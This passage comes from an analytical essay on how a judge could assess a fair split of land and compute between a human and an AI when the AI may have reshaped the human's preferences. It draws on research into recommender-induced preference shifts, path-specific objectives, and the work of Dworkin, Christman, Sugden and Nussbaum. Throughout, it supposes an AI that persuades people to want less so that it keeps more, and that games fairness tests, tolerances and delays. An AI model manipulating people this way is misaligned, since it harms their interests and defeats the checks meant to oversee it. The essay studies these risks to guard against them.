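As before, R_θ scores an action from the standpoint of a person in cognitive state θ. The new term, P(θₜ = θ | π_noop), is the probability that the person would have been in state θ at step t if the AI had always done nothing. The score for each step is therefore an average over the states the person might have been in without the AI's influence, weighted by these probabilities, rather than the score from the starting state alone.

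This formula ranks an AI's courses of action, whereas an envy test compares two finished shares. To adapt it, a judge can keep the weights and apply them to the values of the shares. With p(θ) as the probability of state θ on the day of the judgement, a division passes the expected-utility version if

Σ_θ p(θ) u_θ(Xᵢ) ≥ Σ_θ p(θ) u_θ(Xⱼ).

Alternatively, the judge can add up the probabilities of all the states in which the person would not envy the other party and require the total to reach a threshold, such as 80%.

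Suppose that, without AI, w would have been 0.15 with probability 80% and 1 with probability 20%. The human's own share is worth 60 in both cases. The AI's share is worth 55 in the first and 140 in the second, an average of 72. The original division therefore fails the expected-utility version but passes the probability version at a threshold of 80%.

The result of the expected-utility test depends on an arbitrary choice of units. So far, one unit of land has been worth 1. If one unit of compute is worth 1 instead, land is worth 1/w, and the human still ranks the shares the same way in each case. But the average values become 332 for the human's share and 321 for the AI's, so the division now passes the test. Envy-freeness requires only a ranking of the shares, but averaging across different sets of preferences also requires a common scale of utility.

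The probability version doesn't have this problem, so it fits an envy test better. But it ignores how strong the envy would be. In the example, the judge approves a division even though there is a 20% chance that the uninfluenced human would have compared 60 with 140. Raising the threshold to 95% would reject this division, but any threshold would need to be justified.

### Estimating preferences without a recommender

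A judge needs the probabilities to use either version. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to estimate something similar. At each step, a recommender shows a user a list of items and the user picks one. The user's preferences give every item a value, but researchers can see only the lists and the picks.

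The method starts with records of users' interactions with past recommenders. It assumes that people tend to choose what they value more, with some randomness. Carroll and colleagues think the problem would be too hard without an assumption of this kind. They train a neural network to use a user's history to estimate a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step. They use this assumption about choices to turn the distribution into a prediction of the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match users' actual choices.

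The trained network can then simulate how a user would respond to a recommender that nobody has deployed. The new recommender selects a list, the network predicts a pick, and the program adds both to the user's history as if they had happened. Repeating this produces one possible future, and many runs produce a distribution of later preferences. A second version estimates how a person's preferences would have developed if they had met a different recommender from the start, which is closer to what judging shares requires. One network infers the user's initial preferences from their later picks, and another simulates forward from there.

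The 2022 paper uses a recommender that shows items at random to represent having no recommender at all. Its preferred comparison would have been with how preferences develop in an "omniscient" user, who can see and process all the available content. Such a user would be idealised as well as uninfluenced. A random feed prevents the recommender from steering users, though it doesn't make them omniscient.

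Finally, the method needs a measure of how far a recommender has moved people. The paper uses

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ],

where xₜ is the item the user picks, uₜ is the user's preferences under the recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences they would have had under the random one. The product x·u is the value of item x to someone with preferences u. D is therefore large when people are happily choosing things that they would not have valued without the recommender's influence. This resembles engineered contentment, with picks in place of shares.

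### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because checking an estimate requires knowing the true preferences, which nobody knows for real people. Each simulated user's preferences were a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. The users gradually adopted preferences they expected to be easier to satisfy. The researchers also made users' choices less random around 80° and especially around 270°, so a recommender could earn more engagement by shifting their preferences there.

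They compared "myopic" recommenders, which maximise engagement one step at a time, with long-term ones, which maximise it over a series of interactions. They also trained versions with a penalty for moving users away from their initial preferences and from the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. The table shows the total value of users' picks, judged by three sets of preferences, when the researchers used the simulated users' true behaviour for both training and scoring.

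| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under the random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender did best when judged by the preferences its users ended up with and worst by the other two standards. The penalty reversed this, but the value of users' picks, judged by their preferences at the time, fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

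In practice, researchers would have to use the learned model instead of users' true behaviour. The learned model still ranked the penalised long-term recommender above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the value of the unpenalised one's picks, judged by users' preferences under the random recommender, at 2.05 when the true value was −1.09. This error matters less for choosing between recommenders, which requires only a ranking, than for an envy test, where a similar error could cause the test to miss envy.

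The simulation was also favourable to the method in some ways. The researchers knew the users' choice rule, although the method also coped with a moderately wrong one. In half of the records, the recommender had shown the random recommender's list about 80% of the time, so the network's data included conditions close to the baseline. A judge of the land-and-compute division might have no records of people living in anything like a world without AI. The judge would also most need the version that reconstructs a different past, which did somewhat worse than the others.

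### Later work on recommenders

Research since 2022 has complicated several of the method's assumptions, including that people's choices show what they like. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) and *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) model people who sometimes ignore a recommendation on purpose to protect their "innate" preferences. Someone who skips a video for fear of getting hooked may like it very much, and a rule that treats every skip as a lack of interest would get their preferences wrong.

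Random exposure is not neutral either. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) offers a theory of how people discover their tastes through consumption. People learn what they value from varied experience, but they learn little from things that always come together, which can preserve a bias. A random feed could therefore lead people to discover tastes they would never have discovered without a recommender.

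Instead of using a simulation, researchers could change the recommender for some real users and observe the results, but the effects may outlast the experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which draws on a field experiment, describes how this can happen. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in a topic rarely shows it to them, so it collects little data that would correct the estimate. A temporary change that shows them more of the topic provides that data, and the recommender may then keep showing it after the experiment ends. A period of random recommendations could likewise change the system that researchers meant to use for comparison.

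*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the general trade-off between studying real users and running simulations. Studies of real users are more realistic, but they are usually short and depend on what the platforms allow. Simulations can explore long periods and situations that never happened, but their results may not hold outside their assumptions. A judge would most want both realism and a long period of observation when assessing long-term influence on preferences.

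### Removing the reason to influence people

A designer can try to remove the AI's incentive to influence people's preferences, instead of measuring that influence afterwards. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how to train an AI this way, starting from a diagram of causes and effects. An AI's action can affect its reward directly, for example by showing a user an article they already want to read, or through the user's preferences, by making the user easier to please.

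Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method that scores each action as if the user's preferences were what they would have been under some default action, while still counting the action's other effects. The AI therefore can't raise its score by changing the user's preferences.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective computes its reward as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will take the short way.

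The designer has to decide how preferences would have developed under the default. The designer can hold preferences at their starting values, which corresponds to a snapshot. Other options are to assume a rule for how preferences usually change, or to simulate their development under a default policy, which corresponds to a counterfactual baseline. Farquhar and colleagues consider this last option the most principled, provided the designer can simulate the system well enough.

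In a simulated recommender where users became more interested in whatever they saw, all three choices reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy. The random default policy did slightly better than the others. But preferences still drifted considerably, because even a completely random recommender changed what users liked. So an AI with no incentive to change people's preferences can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only when such side effects are unlikely to do harm.

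The counterfactual envy test removes the same path in a different way. If a judge uses the value w would have had without AI to calculate how much compute the AI must hand over, the AI gains nothing by lowering w, however it was trained. The two approaches can work together. The test also covers side effects, since an accidental fall in w doesn't change the calculation either, but it can't stop the AI from changing people for reasons unrelated to their shares.

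### When people would have been worse off without AI's influence

Carroll and colleagues object that an AI guided by natural shifts does not help people improve their preferences more than they would have anyway. Kanwal and Tran add that a baseline of no intervention fails when people would face harm without intervention, such as addiction or discrimination.

Suppose a woman grew up hearing that computing was not for people like her. Without AI, she would value compute at 0.15. An AI tutor then shows her what she could do with it, and her value rises to 1. She now compares 60 with 140 and strongly envies the AI. But under the counterfactual rule, the judge compares 60 with 55 and approves the division. The judge ignores her new value because an AI taught her to want more, so the AI keeps the compute.

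One reply is to require a division to pass two tests, one based on people's current preferences and one based on the preferences they would have had without AI. Engineered contentment would fail the second test, and the woman's share would fail the first. Requiring both favours the human, because the AI must still hand over compute when an honest argument has lowered w.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter version of this idea, called ParetoUD, for AI behaviour in general. It accepts a policy only if the policy is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. They acknowledge that inaction may be the only policy that qualifies, and Kanwal and Tran think it often would be. A similar test for divisions would always leave at least one option, since nobody envies anyone under an even split, whatever their preferences. But as the previous section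 showed, an even split can be worse for both parties than a division that fails the test.

Kanwal and Tran would instead fit the baseline to the situation. For an AI tutor, the right comparison might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. The woman's new preference would then count if a human tutor would have had the same effect. But somebody has to choose the comparison, and that choice involves a view about which influences are good.

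They also suggest allowing some influence, with limits on how far an AI may move people's preferences from the baseline, both in total and at any one step. If shares were judged this way, even a small allowance could be valuable to the AI. If w would have been 0.25 without AI, the AI has to hand over 10 units of compute. But if the judge tolerates a shift of 0.05, the AI can lower w to 0.2 and hand over nothing.

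### Influence that still pays

Carroll and colleagues also show that an AI guided by natural shifts can still have a reason to change people. Derek, the man who wants to be a poet but would hate the life, would go on wanting to be one if his AI assistant did nothing, so his uninfluenced preferences still favour turning him into a poet. As with the snapshot, an envy test mostly avoids this problem, though an AI could still gain by acting on the person's neighbours to lower a no-contact baseline.

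### When doing nothing has no clear meaning

Inaction is easy to define for a new chatbot that nobody has used, but much harder to define for a system that people already rely on. A search engine that did nothing might return a blank page, an alphabetical list or last year's results, and each would affect people differently. Withdrawing a widely used system would also change what people want. Someone who had relied on an AI to do their job might suddenly value compute far more, so switching the system off could have very different effects from never having built it.

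Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, but argue that the idea is still useful for analysing AI systems in theory. Where it is especially hard to define, they say, designers should be especially cautious about influence. That is reasonable advice for designers, but it doesn't help a judge who has to reach a verdict in those cases.

A better reply for the judge is that the exact value of w often doesn't matter. If every plausible meaning of inaction puts w between 0.4 and 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.2, the judge can reject the original division without choosing among those meanings.

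If the plausible values lie on both sides of 0.2, say from 0.15 to 0.5, the judge can require a division that passes at every value in that range. With 60 units of land, the human needs 30 units of compute, the amount that removes their envy at w = 0.5. If the true value was 0.15, the AI loses 30 units it could have kept. A defender of the rule can answer that the AI should bear this loss, because its influence is why nobody can simply ask the human what they want.

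## Judging shares without a pre-AI baseline

A baseline, whether a snapshot or a counterfactual, replaces what people want now with what they once wanted or would have wanted. Some philosophers and economists think a judge can assess shares without this substitution. The judge could accept current preferences as long as they formed under good conditions, measure shares by the goods and opportunities in them, or require a division to count as fair under each of several sets of preferences.

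### Freedom to form ambitions before the auction

Ronald Dworkin, who defended following Margo's earlier wishes, also devised a theory of equal shares. In *Equality of Resources* (1981), he imagined shipwreck survivors who auction all the resources of an uninhabited island. Each starts with the same number of clamshells, and bidding continues until everything has sold and nobody wants to change their bids. The result is envy-free because anyone who preferred another survivor's bundle could have bought it with their own shells.

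Dworkin thought envy-freeness was not enough. Someone dividing the island's goods could first trade them all for plovers' eggs and old claret, then give every survivor an identical bundle. No survivor would envy another's bundle, but one who disliked both eggs and claret would have reason to complain.

The human also does better under the auction in the land-and-compute example. If w is 0.1 and the AI bids honestly, the human spends all their shells on land and the AI spends all of its on compute. The human gets 100 units of land instead of 60.

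The AI can still gain from persuasion when both bidders want the same thing. Suppose both value land at 1 per unit, but the human values compute at 3 and the AI values it at 2. With 100 shells each, they bid the price of land up to 2/3 of a shell and the price of compute up to 4/3. The human buys 75 units of compute, and the AI gets everything else, which it values at 150. If the AI first persuades the human to lower w to 0.1, the human buys all the land. The AI then gets all the compute for the same 100 shells and values it at 200.

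So it matters how the bidders came to want what they bid for. In *The Place of Liberty* (1987), Dworkin proposed a "principle of authenticity". Before the auction, people must be free to form, examine and test the convictions, projects and tastes they bring to it, and afterwards they must remain free to revise them. The principle supports familiar liberties such as freedom of conscience, speech and association.

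It also explains how Dworkin could rank equality so high without endangering these liberties. A review of his later book *Sovereign Virtue* in The New York Review of Books quotes his view that liberty must lose any genuine contest with equality, and notes that much depends on the word "genuine". Dworkin thought such contests would be rare, because an auction would produce equal shares only if the people in it had been free to form their own ambitions.

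Suppose that, while w was falling to 0.1, the human could read other sources, talk to people who disagreed with the AI and try out some compute. Under Dworkin's principle, the judge then has no reason to disregard the new value, and the original division passes the envy test. If the AI chose everything the human read on the subject, the judge should not rely on 0.1. But instead of looking for an older value, the judge can postpone the division until the human has had a real chance to form a view. Somebody has to hold the compute in the meantime, and if the AI holds it, the AI gains from every delay.

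Dworkin held that the principle also protects people's freedom to influence what others want, because their own success in the auction partly depends on others' preferences. This is awkward if the AI counts as a bidder, because it can then claim the same freedom. An AI that is more persuasive than expert debaters and can talk to every bidder at once would gain far more from this freedom than the people it talks to.

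### Christman's historical test

Philosophers of autonomy have tried to say more exactly when a desire is a person's own. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin looked at "higher-order" desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Roughly, a smoker's craving is their own if they want to have it, and not their own if they wish it would go away. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, objected that indoctrination and manipulation can produce higher-order desires too. An AI that lowered w to 0.1 could also leave the human glad that it had. Hyun concluded that a person's values are authentic only if those values have a causal history free of coercion and manipulation.

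The political philosopher John Christman had already proposed a test of this historical kind in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Mele (2020; first published in 1993) quotes its conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. On Christman's test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. This lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the person's reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

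In this test, a judge considers how the human would have reacted to watching w fall and understanding why. The judge does not have to work out what w would have been without AI, as a counterfactual baseline would require. Suppose the AI tried many arguments, kept using whichever lowered w most, and stood to keep 40 units of compute. The new value fails if a human who learned this halfway through would have broken off the conversations, and passes if they would have carried on because the arguments still seemed good.

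A judge could carry out the test by telling the human how the AI selected its arguments and what it gained from them, allowing some time for reflection, and then asking about compute again. This would catch influence that works only while people are unaware of it, but not influence that continues after they learn of it.

Christman later made "non-alienation" the central condition of the test, which means roughly that the person would not feel estranged from the desire after reflecting on how they came to have it. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) assesses the revised test. The revision could reverse the verdict on the land-and-compute division, because a human who might have resisted at w = 1, had they known what the AI was doing, may look back on the episode with gratitude at w = 0.1. If the test depends on how the changed person feels about the change, the AI has a reason to influence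 that feeling too.

People may also be unable to do the necessary reflection. Christman acknowledged in *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* (2005) that an account centred on competence and self-reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Few of us could confidently say why we stopped wanting something five years ago, let alone whether we would have resisted the change.

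### Limits on how an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran focus instead on the AI's conduct. They suggest that an AI should serve people's wellbeing only within certain constraints on how it changes them. Someone judging shares could apply these constraints by accepting a preference if the AI met them while the preference was forming.

One constraint concerns "inner coherence". Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. These layers can conflict, as when someone takes on extra work to support their family and the long hours harm family life. The constraint is

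J_coh(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh.

Here τ is the whole course of the interaction, θₜ is the person's layered preferences at step t, and sₜ is the situation together with the person's beliefs about it. D_coh measures how much the layers disagree about what to do. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, can give later disagreement less weight, and ε_coh is the maximum total disagreement the designer will tolerate.

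Suppose the human plans to open a translation business, for which compute is worth 1 per unit, but the AI has lowered their everyday desire for compute to 0.1. If D_coh is the gap between these two values, it is 0.9 each month. Over ten months with no discounting, the total is 9, which violates the constraint if the tolerance is 2. But if the AI also talks the human out of the business after the first month, the gap closes and the total is only 0.9. Kanwal and Tran want systems to bring people's practical choices into line with their deeper commitments. But the sum falls just as much when the commitments change to match the choices, so an AI can satisfy this constraint by persuading people more thoroughly.

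Another constraint, "reflective endorsement", is

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl,

where θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of the period. D_refl is high if the person, looking back, would have preferred some readily available alternative to what happened. It is meant to stop an AI from satisfying momentary wants that people later regret. But a human who has come to value compute at 0.1 looks back from w = 0.1. They have the land they care about and don't miss the compute, so D_refl is low. Engineered contentment passes this constraint, and the more complete the contentment, the more easily it passes.

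Kanwal and Tran add constraints that could catch some of these cases. The limits on how far an AI may shift people's preferences would help, but measuring the shift requires a baseline. "Epistemic integrity" requires that the factual beliefs behind people's preferences do not become less accurate on average. This rules out lowering w with false claims about what compute can do. It doesn't cover moral disagreement, so an AI could still persuade someone to care less about being independent of AI companies.

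Even a requirement to be truthful needs a lot of interpretation. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted sourced claims, some expert opinion, and some the inclusion of unpopular views. An AI that cites accurate sources but never mentions the case for owning compute would satisfy only some of these people.

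The remaining constraint, which Kanwal and Tran call "empowerment under uncertainty", is that the less certain an AI is about what someone wants, the more it should favour keeping that person's options open. In the land-and-compute case, this suggests leaving the human with some compute while it is unclear whether w should be 1 or 0.1.

The proposal is a framework that leaves open how to measure disagreement and where to set the tolerances, and those choices would determine many verdicts.

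### What to use when a preference fails

The conditions under which a preference formed can lead a judge to reject w = 0.1, but they don't supply another value. The judge then has to either wait and ask again, as Dworkin's theory suggests, or use a baseline after all.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of a wider group of proposals, in which economists and philosophers filter out preferences formed while people were addicted, biased or badly informed. These filters can only exclude preferences, and they depend on judgements made outside the preferences, such as what counts as full information. The paper recommends "thick models of value", which would record people's reasons as well as their rankings. If the human wanted compute to run a business without relying on an AI company, a judge could check whether that reason still applied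 after w had fallen. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

### Sugden's case for trusting present choices

The economist Robert Sugden rejects the view that preferences must meet some standard before they carry authority. Economists usually assume that people have coherent preferences that remain stable under experience and reflection. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, argues that such preferences often may not exist. In experiments, people who face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes choose differently about 25% of the time.

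He also describes an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. Participants listened to an annoying sound and considered whether they would hear it again for a sum based on the first three digits of their social security number, such as $3.56 for 356. They then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again. People with above-median numbers asked for 60% more than people with below-median numbers, although everyone knew the sum came from their own social security number.

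Results like these weaken the case for baselines as well as for formation conditions. If a random number can move people's valuations this much, the human's earlier value of 1 for compute may be no more considered than the later 0.1, in which case a snapshot would preserve whichever arbitrary value came first.

Sugden nevertheless thinks that such preferences matter. In his example, he goes into a shop to buy a newspaper on a hot day and sees a cabinet of chilled, sweet drinks. He dislikes sweetness but is thirsty, and after some hesitation he buys one. He would not have bought any if the drinks had been on a lower shelf. He still values being able to satisfy his desires, "however arbitrary and unstable they may be". His considered view is that he should be free to buy the drink, even though his preference for it is unconsidered.

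Sugden therefore judges economic arrangements by whether they give people the opportunity to satisfy whatever preferences they have when they choose. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, his reply to a critic, the economist Christian Schubert, he bases this criterion on a "responsible agent" who regards future preferences as their own, even if they are not the ones the agent would now like to have. On this view, a human who values compute at 1 today has no complaint against the later self who gives it up.

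Schubert objected that people sometimes want to restrict their own future choices. A human who expects an AI to change their mind might want to bind themselves to w = 1 in advance, which would amount to choosing a personal snapshot. Sugden accepts that people may reasonably want such restraints, for instance against addictive products, but considers these cases exceptional. He points out that markets don't reliably supply binding restraints, because they also supply ways to escape them. Effective restraints may therefore require prohibiting some voluntary trades.

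Sugden's criterion protects the human's freedom to change their mind again, but freedom to trade doesn't restore what they lost by being content with their share when the judge made the division. If w returns to 1, the human can trade land for compute one for one, since the AI values the two equally. But the human began with only 60 units of land, so after trading they will still have 60 units in total, and the AI will have 140. An envy-free division at w = 1 would have given the human 100.

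In the drinks cabinet example, by contrast, the shop may have arranged the cabinet to sell more, but the customer pays only the price of a can and can go elsewhere next time. Sugden's criterion also works best for markets, where trade can increase both sides' opportunities. When a judge divides a fixed stock of compute, any unit one party gets is unavailable to the other, so the principle that more opportunity is better than less doesn't settle who should get it.

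Others accept Sugden's emphasis on agency but think agency requires more than opportunity. *Taking psychology seriously*, a paper in the *Journal of Economic Methodology*, argues that people also need "agentic capabilities" to feel in control of what they do. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden maintains that opportunity comes before particular ingredients of wellbeing, including health and people's sense of their own agency.

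*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) discusses a hard case from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's exchange with Sugden. Mary prefers whichever health insurance plan her employer enrols her in by default, so asking her what she wants doesn't show which default would be better for her. If people likewise grow content with whatever division they start from, asking them whether it is fair will favour the party that proposed it.

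### Floors in resources and capabilities

A judge can avoid these questions by looking at what people have instead of how they feel about it. One way is to set a resource floor, which requires that the human receive at least a set amount of each important good. If the floor for compute is 30 units, the original division fails at every value of w, so the AI can't make it pass by persuading the human.

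The judge has to either set a separate floor for each good or find weights for adding land and compute together. Market prices aren't neutral weights, because they partly depend on what people want. If land sells for 1 and compute for 0.2, the human's 60 units of land and the AI's share are both worth 60. An AI might therefore make the original shares look equal by persuading enough people to want less compute, unless demand from other AI systems kept the price up.

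The economist Amartya Sen argued that equal goods do not give people equal chances in life, since someone with a disability may need more money than someone else to get around. He proposed looking at people's capabilities instead. The philosopher Jens Peter Brune explains Sen's terms in the journal *Public Reason*. "Functionings" are aspects of how a person lives, such as being well nourished. "Capabilities" are the real opportunities a person has to lead different kinds of life. If one person can run a business with 30 units of compute and another needs 50 because they depend on speech software, a capability floor would set a higher minimum for the second person.

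Adapted preferences were an important reason for moving to capabilities. Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capabilities approach with Sen, made this argument in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), partly by discussing women in India who had come to accept deprivation. On her view, a just society must bring everyone, including people content with less, up to a threshold in certain central capabilities, such as political participation and control over one's material surroundings. If people need compute to find work or challenge an official decision, a human at w = 0.1 is still entitled to enough for those purposes.

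One objection to a floor is that it overrides what people want. Suppose the human has 60 units of land and the AI must hand over 30 units of compute. At w = 0.1, the human values this share at 63, so they would rather have 70 units of land and no compute. The AI would prefer that too, since its own share would be worth 130 to it instead of 110. If w fell because the human learned something true about compute, the floor makes both parties worse off.

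Nussbaum replies to the charge of paternalism that society should guarantee capabilities and leave people free not to use them. Somebody with enough food may choose to fast, and the human could likewise own 30 units of compute and leave them idle. The floor also governs only part of the division, so the parties can divide the other 70 units of compute and all the land by their current preferences. In *Policy Without Paternalism*, Begon offers another reply, which defines capabilities as opportunities to control certain areas of life rather than opportunities to do particular valuable things. People with no interest in computing may still want control over the systems that make decisions about them.

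But leaving the choice to the individual brings back the original problem. According to course notes on Nussbaum from Pomona College, once people may decide whether to use a capability, adaptive preferences affect her theory as much as the theories she criticises. Trade under the snapshot rule poses the same dilemma. If the human can sell their 30 units, an AI can talk the price down, but if they can't, they may be stuck with goods they have good reason to give up. A possible compromise is a permanent right to 30 units that its owner may rent out for a year at a time but never sell. Someone whom an AI persuaded to rent out their units would then lose at most a year's use of the compute before they could reconsider.

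Somebody also has to decide where to set the floor and what happens above it. Brune notes that supporters of the approach disagree about whether a threshold is the right principle. Elizabeth Anderson and Nussbaum favour one, Richard Arneson leans towards equality, and Ingrid Robeyns leaves room for giving priority to the worst off. The choice matters because the stock of compute can grow. If it rises from 100 units to 10,000, a floor of 30 leaves the AI with 9,970. Setting the floor at 30% of the total avoids this, but is harder to justify by a person's needs.

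### Agreement across several sets of preferences

A judge can require a division to count as fair under every plausible set of preferences, instead of deciding which set counts. Dixit and Norman used this approach to criticise advertising, and their criticism held under the tastes people had before a campaign and the tastes they had after it. Carroll and colleagues apply the approach to AI behaviour in ParetoUD, a criterion that compares an AI's actions with inaction.

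The "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π, meaning a rule for choosing the AI's actions, is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ.

EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π when the person judges every step from cognitive state θ, which can be any state they could reach. π_noop is the inaction policy. Several policies may qualify, so the "Pareto" part rules out a policy if another qualifying policy is at least as good by every set of preferences and better by at least one.

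Carroll and colleagues designed the criterion to permit good influence. Tutors and therapy chatbots exist partly to change people, and a ban on all influence would defeat that purpose. But a policy fails if it is worse than inaction by even one set of preferences. In Bob's case, every policy that ever shows him conspiracy theories is worse than inaction by the preferences of his natural state, so only inaction passes.

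The veto also blocks influence that most people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence on Bob seem desirable. Since the criterion depends only on that structure, inaction is still the only policy that passes. They expect this in many settings, and suggest that designers should reconsider whether to build the system where no action is unambiguously good.

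A judge can apply the same idea to the land-and-compute division by requiring that the human not envy the AI at both w = 1 and w = 0.1. As before, the AI must not envy the human. Each pair in the table gives the value a party puts on its own share, then the value it puts on the other's.

| Human's share | Human at w = 1 | Human at w = 0.1 | AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 land | 60, 140 | 60, 50 | 140, 60 | fails |
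| 100 compute | 100, 100 | 10, 100 | 100, 100 | fails |
| 60 land, 40 compute | 100, 100 | 64, 46 | 100, 100 | passes |
| 50 land, 50 compute | 100, 100 | 55, 55 | 100, 100 | passes |
| 100 land | 100, 100 | 100, 10 | 100, 100 | passes |

The requirement at w = 1 defeats the AI's persuasion. The requirement at w = 0.1 also prevents the failure of the snapshot rule in which the human receives all the compute and later stops caring about it. Together with the AI's freedom from envy, the two requirements mean that the human must have exactly 100 units in total, at least 50 of them land. The Pareto step then favours giving the human all the land and the AI all the compute, because the human at w = 0.1 likes this division best, while the AI and the human at w = 1 are indifferent among all the divisions that pass.

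The result is less generous if the human's two values lie on either side of the AI's. Suppose the human valued compute at 2 before the AI's influence and values it at 0.1 now. As in the snapshot example, the value of 2 limits the human to at most 50 units of land and requires at least 50 of compute. Passing at w = 0.1 without making the AI envious requires at least 50 units of land. Only an even split satisfies both. The even split is the option that remains when preferences differ too much, as inaction is for an AI system.

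Including every value of w that an AI could bring about has the advantage of reducing what the AI gains by being able to change people. The more persuasive the AI is, the wider the range of values and the more divisions fail. If the range covers every positive value, the human must receive at least half of each good.

ParetoUD's comparison with inaction transfers less well to judging shares. A judge who copied it would approve a new division if every set of preferences ranked the human's new share at least as high as their old one. This would protect a human who started with an even split well, since at w = 1 they value that share at 100 and 60 units of land at 60. But a human who started with nothing would count as better off with a single unit of land. An envy test avoids this problem because it compares the human's share with the AI's, whatever each held before.

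The judge must still decide which sets of preferences to include. Using w = 1 alongside the current value brings in a snapshot, so this version still partly needs a baseline. Leaving out w = 1 would let the original division pass, and adding w = 2 would rule out everything but an even split, so both sides have reason to argue about which values to include.

### What each position needs to know and leaves open to abuse

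| Position | What the judge needs to know | How a party could still exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin's authenticity | Whether people were free to form and test what they want | Persuade within the rules, or use the compute while the division waits |
| Christman's historical test | Whether the person would have resisted if they had understood the process | Make the person content with the process as well as the share |
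| Kanwal and Tran's constraints | How the person's preferences and beliefs changed, and how much change to tolerate | Change every layer of preferences together |
| Sugden's present choice | What people choose now | Persuade them before they choose |
| Resource floor | How much of each good people have, and what minimum is justified | Persuade whoever sets the floor, or buy the goods back cheaply |
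| Capability floor | What each person can do with their share | Exaggerate what a small share makes possible |
| Agreement across preferences | Which sets of preferences to include | Add or remove a set |

Of these tests, a resource floor requires the least knowledge of people's minds, so it is also the hardest to pass by changing what they want. Its weakness is that it can give people goods they have no use for. Present choice avoids that waste but doesn't protect against earlier persuasion. Formation conditions fall between the two, and they depend on facts about a person's past that the AI may know better than the judge does.

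A judge can combine these positions to limit the harm from any one mistake. Suppose the human has 60 units of land, and a floor guarantees them 30 units of compute that they cannot sell. At w = 1, the AI must hand over 40 units of compute to remove the human's envy. If the AI persuades the human to lower w to 0.1 and the judge wrongly accepts the new value, the AI must still hand over 30 units. Persuasion then lets the AI keep 10 extra units, compared with 40 if there were no floor.

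## Can uninfluenced preferences be known?

A snapshot baseline needs a record of what people wanted before AI influenced them, and a counterfactual baseline needs an estimate of what they would want without that influence. Few useful records exist, and the estimates depend on assumptions that more data would not confirm.

### What the existing records contain

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so large surveys from before that date are a natural place to look for preferences held before AI influence. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), by the economist Armin Falk and colleagues, describes one of them, the Global Preferences Survey. In 2012, about 80,000 people in 76 countries answered questions about patience, risk, trust, altruism and how readily they return favours or punish unfair treatment. One question was how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would give to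 a good cause. The World Values Survey has interviewed people in waves since 1981. In one question, respondents place themselves on a ten-point scale between more equal incomes and stronger incentives to work hard.

Neither survey covers sharing resources with artificial minds, or how much compute people would want. Their questions about fairness and generosity are no substitute, because the envy test requires a person's own ranking of the shares. Someone who would give away 300 of the 1,000 euros might value compute at 0.1 or at 2. The surveys could help a judge see how much inequality people used to accept, for instance when setting a resource floor. But the published answers are anonymous, so they provide at best a population record, and a division judged by such a record can pass even when many people envy the AI.

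Spending records are slightly better evidence of people's preferences before AI influence. Before 2022, households bought laptops and online storage, and a judge could compare what they paid with the price of land. But someone who rented storage for their photographs in 2021 was not deciding whether to own the processors that would later do their accounts.

### How steady a recorded preference is

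Even a recorded answer to the right question shows only what someone answered on a particular day. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how much people's answers vary over a short period. They asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, as Chan and colleagues had done, but described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, spread over as much as two weeks. Six choices came up twice in every session, with the details in a different order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions.

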